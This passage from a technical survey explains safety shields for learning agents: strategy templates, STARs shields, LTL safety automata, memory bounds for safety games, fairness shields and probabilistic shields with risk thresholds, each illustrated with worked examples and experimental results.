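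Their algorithm turns the parity game into a safety game, for which a most permissive strategy does exist. In the corridor, for example, we can require the robot to reach a charger by step 10. This is a safety rule, and a table whose entries include the number of steps taken can enforce it. A longer limit gives the robot more freedom but requires a larger table. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) notes that the algorithm's permissive strategy covers the memoryless strategies and also every strategy that keeps certain counts of unfavourable visits below fixed bounds.

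### Strategy templates

A step limit rules out some agents that would have reached the goal later. *Strategy templates* avoid this by saying what has to happen eventually without fixing when. In the version by Anand and colleagues, a template consists of three kinds of restriction on the agent's moves:

- The agent must never take an *unsafe* move.
- It may take a *co-live* move only finitely many times.
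- If it is infinitely often in a state where a *live group* of moves starts, it must take some move from that group infinitely often.

The template for a safety game only has to mark unsafe moves, so it is the same as the table $T$. If the agent must visit a goal again and again, the template also includes live groups. For example, suppose the agent has to keep visiting $c$ or $d$ and can reach either from $a$. The moves from $a$ to $c$ and from $a$ to $d$ then form a live group. If the way to $d$ becomes blocked, an agent that has always gone to $d$ can switch to $c$ without re-solving the game.

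Like the table, a template is a fixed list that any number of strategies can follow. But an observer can't tell from a finite history whether an agent is neglecting a live group or will return to it later.

Templates are also easy to combine when a designer adds a new requirement, though their restrictions can conflict, as the two corridor rules did. Anand and colleagues tested their tool, PESTEL, on more than 1,400 games they adapted from a standard benchmark collection. When requirements were added one at a time, PESTEL was much faster than an existing solver as the number of requirements grew. PESTEL can miss solutions because it does not search every way of resolving a conflict, but it found the whole winning region every time on these benchmarks.

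### Shields that push an agent towards a goal

A shield that enforces a template while an agent is running must prevent endless postponement. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) does this by gradually changing the agent's action probabilities. Its shields, called STARs, work after training and do not alter the agent's policy.

Suppose the policy chooses action $a$ in state $q$ with probability $\mu(a)$. The shield replaces this number with

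$$
\mu''(a)=
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe in } q,\\
\mu(a)-\gamma n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live in } q,\\
\mu(a)+\gamma n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a live group } H,
\end{cases}
$$

and leaves the number for any other action unchanged. Here $n_a$ counts how often the agent has taken $a$ in $q$. The counter $n_H$ records how often the agent has been in a state where $H$ starts since it last took a move from $H$. The *enforcement parameter* $\gamma$ sets how strongly the counters affect the agent. The shield changes negative numbers to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is no higher than a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

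For example, suppose a robot in a hall goes to its charger with probability 0.1 and keeps working with probability 0.9. Let $\gamma$ be 0.1 and $\theta$ be 0.05. After 8 visits to the hall without charging, the charger's number has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, so the two actions are equally likely. After 170 visits, the probability of working has fallen to 0.05, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to charge. The counter then returns to 0. The shield therefore treats the robot differently in the same hall depending on what it did before.

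Anand and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield meets its requirement if it starts where it can win. They also show that, over any fixed number of steps, a shield with suitable settings lowers the probability of each history that could still lead to success by less than any margin chosen in advance. They can't prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, as a safety shield does.

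The first experiment used a robot that had learned to collect as much reward as possible on a grid. The shield also had to make the robot keep visiting a target area. Across 383 random grids, with 100,000 steps on each, a higher $\gamma$ led to more visits but less reward. The trade-off was steeper when the target was far from the rewards, because the robot had to spend more time travelling.

If a robot can reach the target from everywhere and tries every action with some positive probability, it will keep returning to the target even without a shield, though perhaps very rarely. The researchers therefore compared the shielded robot with an unshielded one that had random noise added to its choices. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often, and extra noise never raised the unshielded robot's visits above a low level. Random noise is a weak baseline,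 but the closest earlier tool for enforcing goals was not publicly available.

The test of how large a problem the method could handle used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. The shield had to make them keep producing soups that met extra requirements. The graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shield for the largest took about an hour. As with a safety table, this computation happens once, before the agents start.

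The last experiment used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that the researchers had trained to land safely but not at any particular place. They put a helipad at a random position and compared three versions of the lander in 200 simulations. The safety shield here was meant to stop the craft from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but did nothing to make it land.

| Version | Landed on the helipad | Average steps to land there |
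|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs shield | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield roughly tripled the share of landings on the pad, but those landings took longer. The STARs shield pushed the craft towards the pad, so it landed there more often and sooner. But the 87% figure depends on a good choice of $\gamma$. The proof also doesn't apply to this experiment, because the shield's model was a 60-by-60 grid in which each action moves the craft one cell, while the simulated craft has eight state variables and much more complicated motion.

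## What if the rule itself refers to the past?

With a history-based rule, such as the one about the water tank's valve, the backward computation has no fixed set of bad states to start from. The standard remedy is to add a small machine that records the history needed to check the rule, and to include its record in the state. The rule then depends only on the current enlarged state, so the same proof gives a table of allowed actions. But a shield that uses this table has to keep the record, which is very large for some rules.

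### Turning the rule into a machine

The tank that Alshiekh and colleagues describe holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Each step of the model lasts one second.

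They write the rule in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language for describing sequences of steps. The part about opening the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{closed} \land \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \land \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". So whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for the two steps after that. A second formula, with "open" and "closed" swapped, applies the same rule to closing.

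A *safety automaton* is a finite machine that checks such a rule while the system runs. It has a set $Q$ of states, a starting state, and an update rule $\delta$ that determines its next state from its present state and the latest observation and action. If the steps so far break the rule, the automaton enters an error state and stays there. For the valve, it needs six other states, which record the current setting and how long the valve has had it:

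| Present record | Next setting is "open" | Next setting is "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 step | Open for 2 steps | Error |
| Open for 2 steps | Open for 3 or more | Error |
| Open for 3 or more | Open for 3 or more | Closed for 1 step |
| Closed for 1 step | Error | Closed for 2 steps |
| Closed for 2 steps | Error | Closed for 3 or more |
| Closed for 3 or more | Open for 1 step | Closed for 3 or more |

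The automaton doesn't count beyond three, because the rule treats a valve that has been open for three seconds the same as one that has been open for an hour.

### Pairing the machine with the environment

The *product* of the environment and the automaton is a model whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves to some state in $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$, and the automaton moves to the single state that its update rule gives. For the tank, a pair is bad if the level is out of bounds or the automaton is in its error state.

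The product is an ordinary safety game, so we can compute the winning region as before and list the allowed actions for each pair. The history determines the automaton's state, so every strategy in the original system corresponds to a strategy in the product, and an agent obeys the rule in the original system exactly when it avoids bad pairs in the product. The table therefore still blocks no action that a winning strategy could take.

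The shield is memoryless in the product, because it only looks up the current pair, but in the original system it has memory, because it must store $q$ from one step to the next. For example, when the level is 50 litres and the valve is open, the shield allows the agent to close the valve if it has been open for three seconds, but blocks this if it has been open for only one.

The product game for the tank has 602 states. One stands for every kind of error, and another for every situation in which the tank has done something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count those situations as won, since the shield is responsible only for environments that fit the model. Combinations of six valve records and a hundred water levels would account for the other 600 states.

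In the solved game, the shield lets the agent open the valve only at level 93 or below. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, possibly with no outflow. From level 93, the tank could reach 99 litres, which is below the limit, but from 94 it could reach 100. Closing the valve commits the agent to losing up to 3 litres, so the shield allows it only at level 4 or above.

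The computation also finds lost pairs that look harmless. A level of 96 and a valve that has been open for one second are each within bounds, but the pair is lost because the valve must stay open for two more seconds and may let in 4 litres.

### When the shield needs only one state

A shield needs no record of the past if the rule is state-based and the latest observation determines the model's state. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that the automaton for a state-based rule has only one state besides the error state, so it adds nothing to remember. But if the latest observation doesn't determine the model's state, the shield still has to track that state from step to step.

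A rule that seems to be about the past may meet both conditions if the environment's state already includes the relevant history. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game used in the experiments, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield doesn't need to time the dive, because the oxygen level is part of the game's state. In one of the grid worlds, by contrast, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Its position doesn't show how long it has been there, so the shield has to count the steps. If the designers added a visible timer to each bomb, the rule would become state-based.

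### How much memory a winning strategy needs

A strategy can win by remembering the automaton's state, but it often needs less memory than that. Colcombet and colleagues determined how much memory a strategy needs for every safety objective, including those that no finite automaton can check.

They label each move with a colour and let $W$ be the set of infinite colour sequences that keep the rule. Suppose the play so far has produced the colours $w$. The *left quotient*

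$$w^{-1}W = \{\rho : w\rho \in W\}$$

is the set of continuations that would still keep the rule. We can think of it as Eve's remaining obligation. If the rule is already broken, no continuation is left, and we ignore this case. The smallest automaton for a rule has one working state for each different obligation.

One obligation is stricter than another if it allows only some of the continuations that the other allows. If Eve doesn't know which of the two applies, she can follow the stricter one, provided she can still win under it. Two obligations are *incomparable* if each allows a continuation that the other forbids, and Eve may then have to know which one applies.

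According to the theorem, the number of memory states a winning strategy needs on the worst possible graph is the largest number of pairwise incomparable obligations. This holds for all graphs in which every vertex has finitely many outgoing moves, and for all other graphs if the obligations are *well-founded*, meaning they never form an endless series in which each is stricter than the one before. Any rule that a finite automaton can check meets the second condition, because it has only finitely many obligations.

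The rule that *a* and *b* must not both occur gives Eve one of three obligations, depending on whether she has seen neither letter, only *a* or only *b*. The first is looser than the other two, which are incomparable because one allows *a* forever and the other allows *b* forever. So two memory states are always enough for this rule, and the small game in which Eve has to copy Adam's letter shows that one state is not always enough.

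Next, suppose each move charges or drains a battery, whose level must never fall below zero. Each level has a different obligation, so no finite automaton can check the rule. But any sequence of moves that is safe at level 3 is also safe at level 5. Any two obligations are therefore comparable, and Eve can win without memory whenever she can win at all. The same is true if some moves empty the battery or halve its charge, since having more charge is never worse.

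An upper limit changes this. Suppose the level must stay between 0 and $N$ and each move changes it by 1. An agent at level 3 can safely add one more unit than at level 4, but can safely remove one fewer. The $N+1$ obligations are therefore pairwise incomparable, and on some graphs a winning strategy needs $N+1$ memory states.

In another of their examples, Eve must leave at least one of $k$ colours unseen. Similarly, an agent might be allowed to read some of $k$ files about a patient but never all of them, because together they would identify the patient. The agent's obligation depends on which files it has already read. Adding files to this set makes the obligation stricter, and two sets give incomparable obligations if neither contains the other. By Sperner's lemma, the sets of size $k/2$, rounded down, form a largest collection in which no set contains another. Eve therefore needs $\binom{k}{\lfloor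 k/2\rfloor}$ memory states, which is 6 for $k=4$ and 252 for $k=10$.

| Rule | Different obligations | Memory states for a winning strategy, on the worst graph |
|---|---|---|
| Never see both *a* and *b* | 3 | 2 |
| Keep a battery at zero or above | Infinitely many | 1 |
| Keep a level between 0 and $N$ | $N+1$ | $N+1$ |
| Leave one of 4 colours unseen | 15 | 6 |
| Leave one of 10 colours unseen | 1,023 | 252 |
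| Hold each valve setting for three steps | 6 | 2 |

The last row follows from the valve's automaton. The obligation gets looser the longer the valve has been open, so the three "open" records are nested, and so are the three "closed" ones.

### Why the theorem holds

Let $K$ be the largest number of pairwise incomparable obligations. To show that $K$ memory states are enough, Colcombet and colleagues start with the product, in which Eve's memory is her exact obligation. An obligation is winning at a vertex $v$ if Eve can still meet it from there. Suppose first that there are finitely many obligations. Every winning obligation at $v$ is at least as loose as one of the strictest winning ones. The strictest ones are pairwise incomparable, so there are at most $K$ of them, which we number $L_1(v), L_2(v)$ and so on.

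Eve now remembers only a number $i$, and at vertex $v$ she plays as if her obligation were $L_i(v)$. After a move to $v'$, she updates $i$ to the number of an obligation at $v'$ that is at least as strict as what remains of $L_i(v)$. By induction, the obligation she acts on never allows a continuation that her real obligation forbids. Since she can always meet the obligation she acts on, her real obligation never becomes empty, and she never breaks the rule. She needs so few numbers because the same $i$ can stand for different obligations at different vertices.

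To show that fewer than $K$ states may not be enough, take $K$ histories $w_1,\dots,w_K$ with pairwise incomparable obligations. Adam first plays one of them, say $w_i$, which leads to a vertex where Eve has $K$ options. If she picks option $j$, Adam can choose among continuations that are all allowed after $w_j$, including, for each other history, one that is forbidden after that history. Eve is safe if she picks option $i$, but if she picks any other option, Adam can choose a continuation that is forbidden after $w_i$. She therefore has to tell all $K$ histories apart.

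The condition on the graph or the obligations is necessary. In what Colcombet and colleagues call an outbidding game, Adam names a number and Eve must name one at least as large. The rule has at most three pairwise incomparable obligations. But Eve chooses at a vertex with infinitely many moves, and a strategy with finite memory can pick only finitely many numbers there, so Adam can name a number larger than all of them. Each larger number Adam names makes Eve's obligation stricter, so there is no strictest obligation for her to act on. If Eve instead has to count up one step at a time, she can keep counting forever, which the rule allows.

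### Why a shield may need more memory than a strategy

The theorem gives the amount of memory that a single winning strategy needs, but the most permissive shield can need far more. The following argument is derived from the definitions above and is not part of the theorem of Colcombet and colleagues.

Suppose a system has a single state and two actions, one that charges a battery by 1 and one that drains it by 1. The battery starts at zero and must never go below it. "Always charge" is a memoryless winning strategy. The most permissive shield must also allow the agent to drain the battery whenever the level is at least 1, because doing so is safe. It therefore has to track the level. After three charges it must allow exactly three drains in a row, and after four charges exactly four, so it can't treat the two histories alike. No finite memory is enough, because the agent may charge any number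 of times.

The same reasoning applies to any safety objective if a single agent chooses every colour freely. If two histories leave different obligations, some continuation keeps the rule after one and breaks it after the other. At some point in that continuation, the shield must allow a step after the first history that it must block after the second. So the shield needs a separate state for every obligation, whether or not the obligations are nested. The middle column of the table above shows its memory. An agent that must leave one of ten files unread can read the first file over and over, but the most permissive shield has to distinguish 1,023 sets of files.

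In the water tank example, an agent that can see the level and the current valve setting can win without a timer. It keeps the valve open until the level reaches 98, then closed until the level falls to 1, and repeats. The level takes at least 49 seconds to rise that far and longer to fall, so the valve always holds its setting for long enough. However, this strategy leaves the agent no choice about when to open or close the valve.

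A designer can also give the agent some freedom without a timer. Suppose the shield lets the agent open the valve only at level 50 or below and close it only at level 55 or above. Two seconds after the valve opens, the level is at most 54, so the agent can't close it too soon. Falling from 55 to 50 takes at least five seconds, so the agent can't reopen it too soon either. If the shield also forces the valve closed at 98 and open at 1, it enforces the whole rule. But it blocks many actions that a shield with a timer would allow, such as closing the valve at level 30 after it has been open for a minute.

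### How large the automaton can be

The product has at most as many states as the number of environment states times the number of automaton states, so a large automaton makes the whole computation much more demanding. Alshiekh and colleagues translate LTL formulas into automata with a method that Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi published in 2001. The automaton for the valve is small, but even a short formula can require a huge one.

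Suppose a rule says that whenever a beacon flashes, it must flash again exactly $n$ seconds later. The formula is $\mathbf{G}(\text{flash} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}^n\,\text{flash})$, where $\mathbf{X}^n$ stands for $n$ copies of $\mathbf{X}$. The automaton's state has to record in which of the last $n$ seconds the beacon flashed. There are $2^n$ possibilities, so the automaton needs 1,024 states for ten seconds and over a million for twenty.

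Other rules require a much larger automaton. Suppose an office issues codes of $n$ bits throughout the day, and a code drawn at closing time must differ from all of them. An LTL formula can express this rule by stating that each issued code differs from the final one in the first bit, or in the second, and so on. The formula's length grows only with the square of $n$, but the automaton needs a separate state for each set of codes the office could have issued. There are $2^n$ codes and therefore $2^{2^n}$ such sets, which gives 65,536 states for 4 bits and more than 4 billion for 5 bits.

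A single winning strategy may need much less memory than the automaton has states, so a designer who wants just one controller might look for the smallest memory that works. How hard this is to find depends on what the memory can read. In the theorem of Colcombet and colleagues, the memory reads the exact moves, so its update rule can differ from graph to graph. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2022) studies *chromatic* memory, which reads only the colours and has the advantage that the same memory works on every graph.

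A chromatic memory is enough for a safety rule that a finite automaton can check if and only if any two colour sequences that lead to the same memory state leave comparable obligations. A computer can test whether a given memory meets this condition in polynomial time. But deciding whether any memory with at most $k$ states meets it is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. The researchers who proved these results also wrote a program that finds a smallest memory using SAT solvers, which are fast on many problems of this kind.

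If a memory is enough on every finite graph where one player makes all the moves, it is also enough on every graph with two players, so the difficulty does not come from the opponent.

Chromatic memory, which reads only the colours of moves, can also need more states than memory that reads the exact moves. In one example, a play breaks the rule if both *a* and *b* occur and then both *c* and *d* occur. No three obligations are pairwise incomparable, so two states are enough for memory that reads the exact moves, but chromatic memory needs three.

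This search helps little with the most permissive shield, because that shield may have to distinguish all the obligations anyway. The smallest deterministic automaton that distinguishes them is unique, and standard algorithms can quickly compute it from any larger one for the same rule.

### Fairness shields and their tallies

Some rules concern totals over many decisions. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, consider a program that recommends whether to accept each applicant for a job or a loan. The shield sees the applicant's group, *a* or *b*, and the program's recommendation, and makes the final decision. One of their rules, *demographic parity*, requires that after $T$ applicants the acceptance rates of the two groups differ by at most a threshold $\kappa$:

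$$\left|\frac{n_{a1}}{n_a} - \frac{n_{b1}}{n_b}\right| \le \kappa,$$

where $n_a$ applicants from group *a* have appeared and $n_{a1}$ of them were successful, and similarly for *b*.

Suppose $T$ is 100 and $\kappa$ is 0.1, and the last applicant comes from group *a* with a recommendation to accept. So far, 20 of 50 applicants from group *b* have been accepted. If 24 of 49 from group *a* have been accepted, the shield can accept this applicant, which brings the rates to 50% for group *a* and 40% for group *b*. If 25 have, accepting would bring group *a*'s rate to 52%, so the shield must reject the same applicant. A description of the applicant alone therefore doesn't determine which decisions are allowed.

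The shield doesn't need the order of past decisions. If we ignore the costs of intervening, each step has 2 groups, 2 recommendations and 2 final decisions, so there are $8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, histories of 100 steps. But the rule depends only on the four counts, which can take about 4.6 million combinations of values in that time. Tracking only these counts reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps, $T$. For demographic parity with $T=100$, the computation took about one second.

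The computation also minimises the expected cost of overruling the program. For each tally $m$, let $v(m)$ be the lowest expected future cost. At the end, $v(m)$ is 0 if the tally is fair and infinite if it is not. Before that,

$$v(m)=\sum_{(g,r,c)}\theta(g,r,c)\,\min\{\,v(m_{\text{keep}}),\; c+v(m_{\text{change}})\,\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probability that the next applicant comes from group $g$ with recommendation $r$, and $c$ is the cost of changing that recommendation. The tallies after keeping or changing it are $m_{\text{keep}}$ and $m_{\text{change}}$. The tallies with infinite cost are exactly the lost states of the safety game, and the shield picks the lowest-cost decision that avoids them. If the estimated probabilities are wrong, the shield's interventions may have a higher cost than necessary, but it still enforces the rule, provided it accounts for every kind of applicant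 that can appear.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields with classifiers trained on four standard datasets about income, bank customers, credit and criminal reoffending. Without a shield, the classifiers violated demographic parity in 44% of cases. They violated *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among applicants who deserve to be accepted, in 65%. With a shield, they never violated either rule. At a threshold of 0.1, shields for demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than 9 percentage points on average for every dataset and classifier. But for equal opportunity between men and women in the credit data, the loss was more than 50 points.

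When a rule has to hold at the end of every period, counting from the beginning, a shield that resets its tally each period can violate it. In an example from Cano and colleagues, each period has 50 applicants. In the first, 1 applicant comes from group *a* and 49 from *b*, and the shield rejects them all. In the second, 49 come from *a* and 1 from *b*, and it accepts them all. Each period is fair by itself, but over both periods the acceptance rate is 98% for group *a* and 2% for group *b*.

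Resetting the tally is safe if the two groups are equally large in every period. Another solution is a stricter rule that keeps each group's acceptance rate within the same fixed range in every period, for example between 40% and 50%. Each group's overall rate then stays in that range too. But such a rate is possible only if each group has enough applicants in each period, and the shield stops intervening in any period where a group has too few. A third kind of shield, called dynamic, carries the totals forward and recomputes its decisions at the start of each period.

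In simulations with ten periods of 50 applicants, the three kinds kept the original rule in these shares of cases:

| Shield | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Resets the tally | 95.7% | 100% |
| Resets the tally, with a fixed range for each rate | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Carries the totals forward | 100% | 100% |

The shields that reset the tally did well even though the groups were never equally large in every period. Those with a fixed range did worse because they often had too few applicants from one group and so did not intervene. The dynamic shield never broke the rule, but its totals grow for as long as it runs. It is not known whether there is a periodic shield with the lowest possible cost.

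*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents a later design that keeps a shorter record. It uses the example of a website that shows advertisements from two companies. If both pay the same, company A's share of the advertisements should stay between 0.4 and 0.6 after an initial period and approach 0.5 in the long run. Suppose A has had 40 of the first 100 places. Giving the next place to B would lower A's share to 40/101, just below the limit, so a shield that must never break the rule has to choose A. Such a shield may do nothing for a long time and then suddenly take full control.

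An *energy shield* intervenes earlier and at random. When A's share $\mu$ is above 0.5, the shield might replace an advertisement from A with probability $2(\mu-0.5)^2$, which is 0.02 at a share of 0.6 and 0.18 at a share of 0.8. It needs to remember only the share and the number of decisions so far, which it uses to update the share. Because both the website and the shield act at random, the share stays within its limits only with high probability.

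## What if a small risk of harm must be accepted?

Sometimes no strategy can rule out harm. If every route through a warehouse passes a wet stairwell, the winning region and the table of allowed actions are both empty. In other cases, the only harmless strategy is for the robot to stay parked. In either case, designers can set a *risk threshold*, the highest probability they will accept of ever reaching a bad state.

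In a finite MDP, a shield needs no memory to make harm as unlikely as possible. It usually does need memory if the designer wants only to keep the probability of harm within the threshold and otherwise leave the agent free. In that case, even unlimited memory can't always give the shield both of the guarantees that the table $T$ gives when the rule allows no risk.

### Making harm as unlikely as possible

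For each state $s$, let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$ that any policy can achieve, with or without memory. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, characterise it as the smallest solution of the equation

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad},\\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

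It has to be the smallest solution because others can be too high. For example, if a robot can stand still in $s$, that option only requires $V(s)=V(s)$, which is true of any number.

An action is *least-risk* in $s$ if it attains the minimum. An agent that always takes least-risk actions has the lowest possible probability of reaching a bad state. To see this, suppose play stops when it reaches a bad state. A least-risk action leaves the expected value of $V$ unchanged, so after $n$ steps it is still $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Since $V$ is 1 in bad states and never negative, the probability of having reached a bad state within $n$ steps is at most $V(s_0)$. This holds for every $n$, so the probability of ever reaching one is also at most $V(s_0)$.

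We can therefore fix one least-risk action per state and get a memoryless policy that minimises the probability of harm. The probability stays at its minimum however the agent chooses among the least-risk actions, so one table of these actions works for every agent. The table blocks nothing that a risk-minimising agent would do, because taking any other action in a state the agent can reach raises the total probability of harm above $V(s_0)$. When $V(s_0)$ is 0, this is the table $T$. Memory becomes useful only when the threshold is higher than $V(s_0)$, so that the agent can take more than the minimum risk.

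### Why a threshold makes the past matter

Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP, which we can describe as a delivery route with three crossings. At each of the first two, a robot can take a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.1, or a detour with no risk. The last crossing has no detour, and the robot crashes there with probability 0.1.

A robot that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability $1-0.9^3=0.271$. With one shortcut, the probability is $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and with none it is 0.1. Under a threshold of 0.2, the robot may therefore take either shortcut but not both. When it arrives at the second crossing, a shield should allow the shortcut if the robot took the detour earlier, and block it otherwise. The robot is in the same state either way. (The paper's introduction gives the threshold as 0.1, but then both shortcuts would always be too risky. A later example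 in the paper uses 0.2, which fits the numbers.)

A memoryless shield would have to block one of the shortcuts for every robot, including robots that would never have taken the other one.

Even a single agent may need memory to maximize its reward. Suppose a robot makes the same round trip forever. On each trip it can take a shortcut, which earns a reward of 1 but causes a crash with probability 0.1, or a detour, which earns nothing and has no risk. The threshold is 0.1. If a memoryless policy takes the shortcut with any positive probability, the robot will eventually crash with probability 1, so the only memoryless policy within the threshold always takes the detour and earns nothing. With one bit of memory, the robot can take the shortcut once and the detour from then on.

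Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trace this problem to how learning agents discount rewards. Later rewards count for less, but a later crash counts as much as an early one. Because of this mismatch, an optimal memoryless policy may not exist.

A risk threshold also isn't a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider, because no finite history proves a violation. A robot can crash even if its policy had a crash probability of only 0.19, and a safe arrival may be luck. The threshold applies to all the journeys the policy could have produced, taken together, and a shield observes only one of them.

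### No shield is both safe and most permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that this difficulty has no general solution, using an example with only five states. From the start state, a coin toss sends a robot to the east gate or the west gate. At either gate, the robot can stop, which is harmless, or drive through, which always causes a crash. The other two states are "stopped" and "crashed", and the threshold is 0.5.

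A policy that drives through one gate and stops at the other crashes with probability 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that drives through both crashes with probability 1. Suppose a shield keeps every policy within the threshold and never interferes with one that is already within it. If a robot behind this shield would drive through either gate, the shield has to stop it at one of them at least, say the east gate.

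Another robot would drive through the east gate but stop at the west one. At the east gate, its history and choice are the same as the reckless robot's, so the shield stops it too. But this robot's policy was acceptable, so the shield shouldn't have interfered. If the shield stops the reckless robot at the west gate instead, the same argument applies with the gates swapped, so no such shield exists.

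The shield needs information about what the robot would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A record of the past doesn't contain that information, so memory can't help.

The theorem applies to every threshold $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1. To adapt the example, let $x$ be the smaller of $\nu/2$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. The opening move leads to each gate with probability $x$, straight to a crash with probability $\nu-x$, and otherwise to safety. Driving through one gate makes the total risk exactly $\nu$, and driving through both makes it $\nu+x$.

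When a rule allows no risk, merging all safe shields produces the most permissive safe shield. Merging fails in the gate example, where some risk is allowed. A shield that blocks only the east gate is safe, and so is one that blocks only the west gate, but the merged shield allows whatever either of them allows, so it blocks neither gate.

### Shields that judge each state separately

An earlier design avoids memory by judging every decision on its own. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute, for each action $a$ in a state, the lowest probability of harm $r(a)$ that is still achievable after taking it. Their shield allows $a$ if

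$$\delta\, r(a) \le \min_{b} r(b),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $b$ ranges over the actions available in that state. At $\delta=1$ the shield allows only least-risk actions, at $\delta=0.5$ it also allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and at $\delta=0$ it allows everything. Operators can change $\delta$ while the system runs, for example to loosen the shield when the agent has stopped making progress.

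No value of $\delta$ makes this rule allow exactly one of the two shortcuts, because at both crossings the shortcut has $r=0.19$ and the detour has $r=0.1$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts and the total risk is 0.271. If $\delta$ is above about 0.53, it blocks both. On a route with twenty optional shortcuts, a shield with $\delta=0.5$ would still allow all of them, although taking them all would bring the probability of a crash to 0.89.

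Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to harm with high probability, because $r(a)$ assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They also consider assuming the worst behaviour instead and blocking every action whose risk would then exceed a fixed limit. This would guarantee a limit on the risk, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action.

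Even without an overall guarantee, blocking the riskiest moves can help a great deal. One experiment used the arcade game Pac-Man, with shields that looked ten steps ahead and learned in advance how the ghosts tend to move. Whether a ghost catches Pac-Man does not depend on which dots are left, so the shield's model could ignore them. For a classic maze, this reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The results cover 300 training games in each maze:

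| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can encircle Pac-Man, and a shield that looks only ten steps ahead can't prevent this for long enough. In a second experiment, a forklift had to fetch packages without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding it at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

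### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

To enforce an overall threshold, a shield must assume something about how the agent would have acted on every unobserved branch. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes it would have acted as unsafely as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added. Suppose that at step $k$ the agent is in state $s_k$ and chooses its next action from a probability distribution $d_k$. Let $Q(s_k,d_k)$ be the lowest probability of harm achievable after that choice, and let $p_k$ be the probability that play would follow the observed history up to that point. The total after step $t$ is

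$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(Q(s_k,d_k)-V(s_k)\big).$$

The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within $\nu-V(s_0)$. Otherwise it restricts the agent to least-risk actions.

On the delivery route, the robot may add $0.2-0.1=0.1$ of risk. Taking the first shortcut adds 0.09. The robot reaches the second crossing with probability 0.9, so taking the shortcut there too would add $0.9\times0.09=0.081$. The total of 0.171 would exceed the limit, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. A robot that took the detour at the first crossing has added no risk, so it may take the second shortcut.

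The optimistic shield has done what we want so far, but it fails if the robot tosses a fair coin at the first crossing and then always asks for the second shortcut. The coin toss adds 0.045 to the risk. If the robot took the shortcut and survived, the next one adds 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. If it took the detour, the next shortcut adds 0.045, for a total of 0.09. The shield allows the shortcut in both cases because, in each, it assumes that the robot would have been careful in the other. The overall probability of a crash is then 0.2305.

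The pessimistic shield instead keeps a running total of how much risk the agent has avoided compared with the most dangerous policy. On the delivery route, the most dangerous policy crashes with probability 0.271, so the robot has to avoid at least 0.071 of that risk before the shield lets it choose freely. Taking the detour at the first crossing lowers the highest possible crash probability to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, so the robot may then take the second shortcut. But the shield never allows the first shortcut, even if the robot would have taken the detour later.

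At the gates, the optimistic shield lets the robot drive through both, while the pessimistic shield lets it drive through neither. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the threshold, though it may let other policies exceed the threshold. They also prove that the pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the threshold and blocks a choice only if some policy that exceeds the threshold would have made the same choices so far.

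Both shields depend on the whole history, but each needs to store only its running total and the probability of the history so far. These are still memory, and since they can take infinitely many values, no finite automaton can always track them exactly.

In experiments, both shields were extreme. A random agent in a corridor with a pit fell in with probability 0.73, yet the optimistic shield blocked none of its actions, even at a threshold of 0.05. A random agent can produce a huge number of histories, each with a tiny probability, so no single history accumulates much risk. The pessimistic shield blocked almost the same actions as a shield that accepts no risk.

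### Saturated shields

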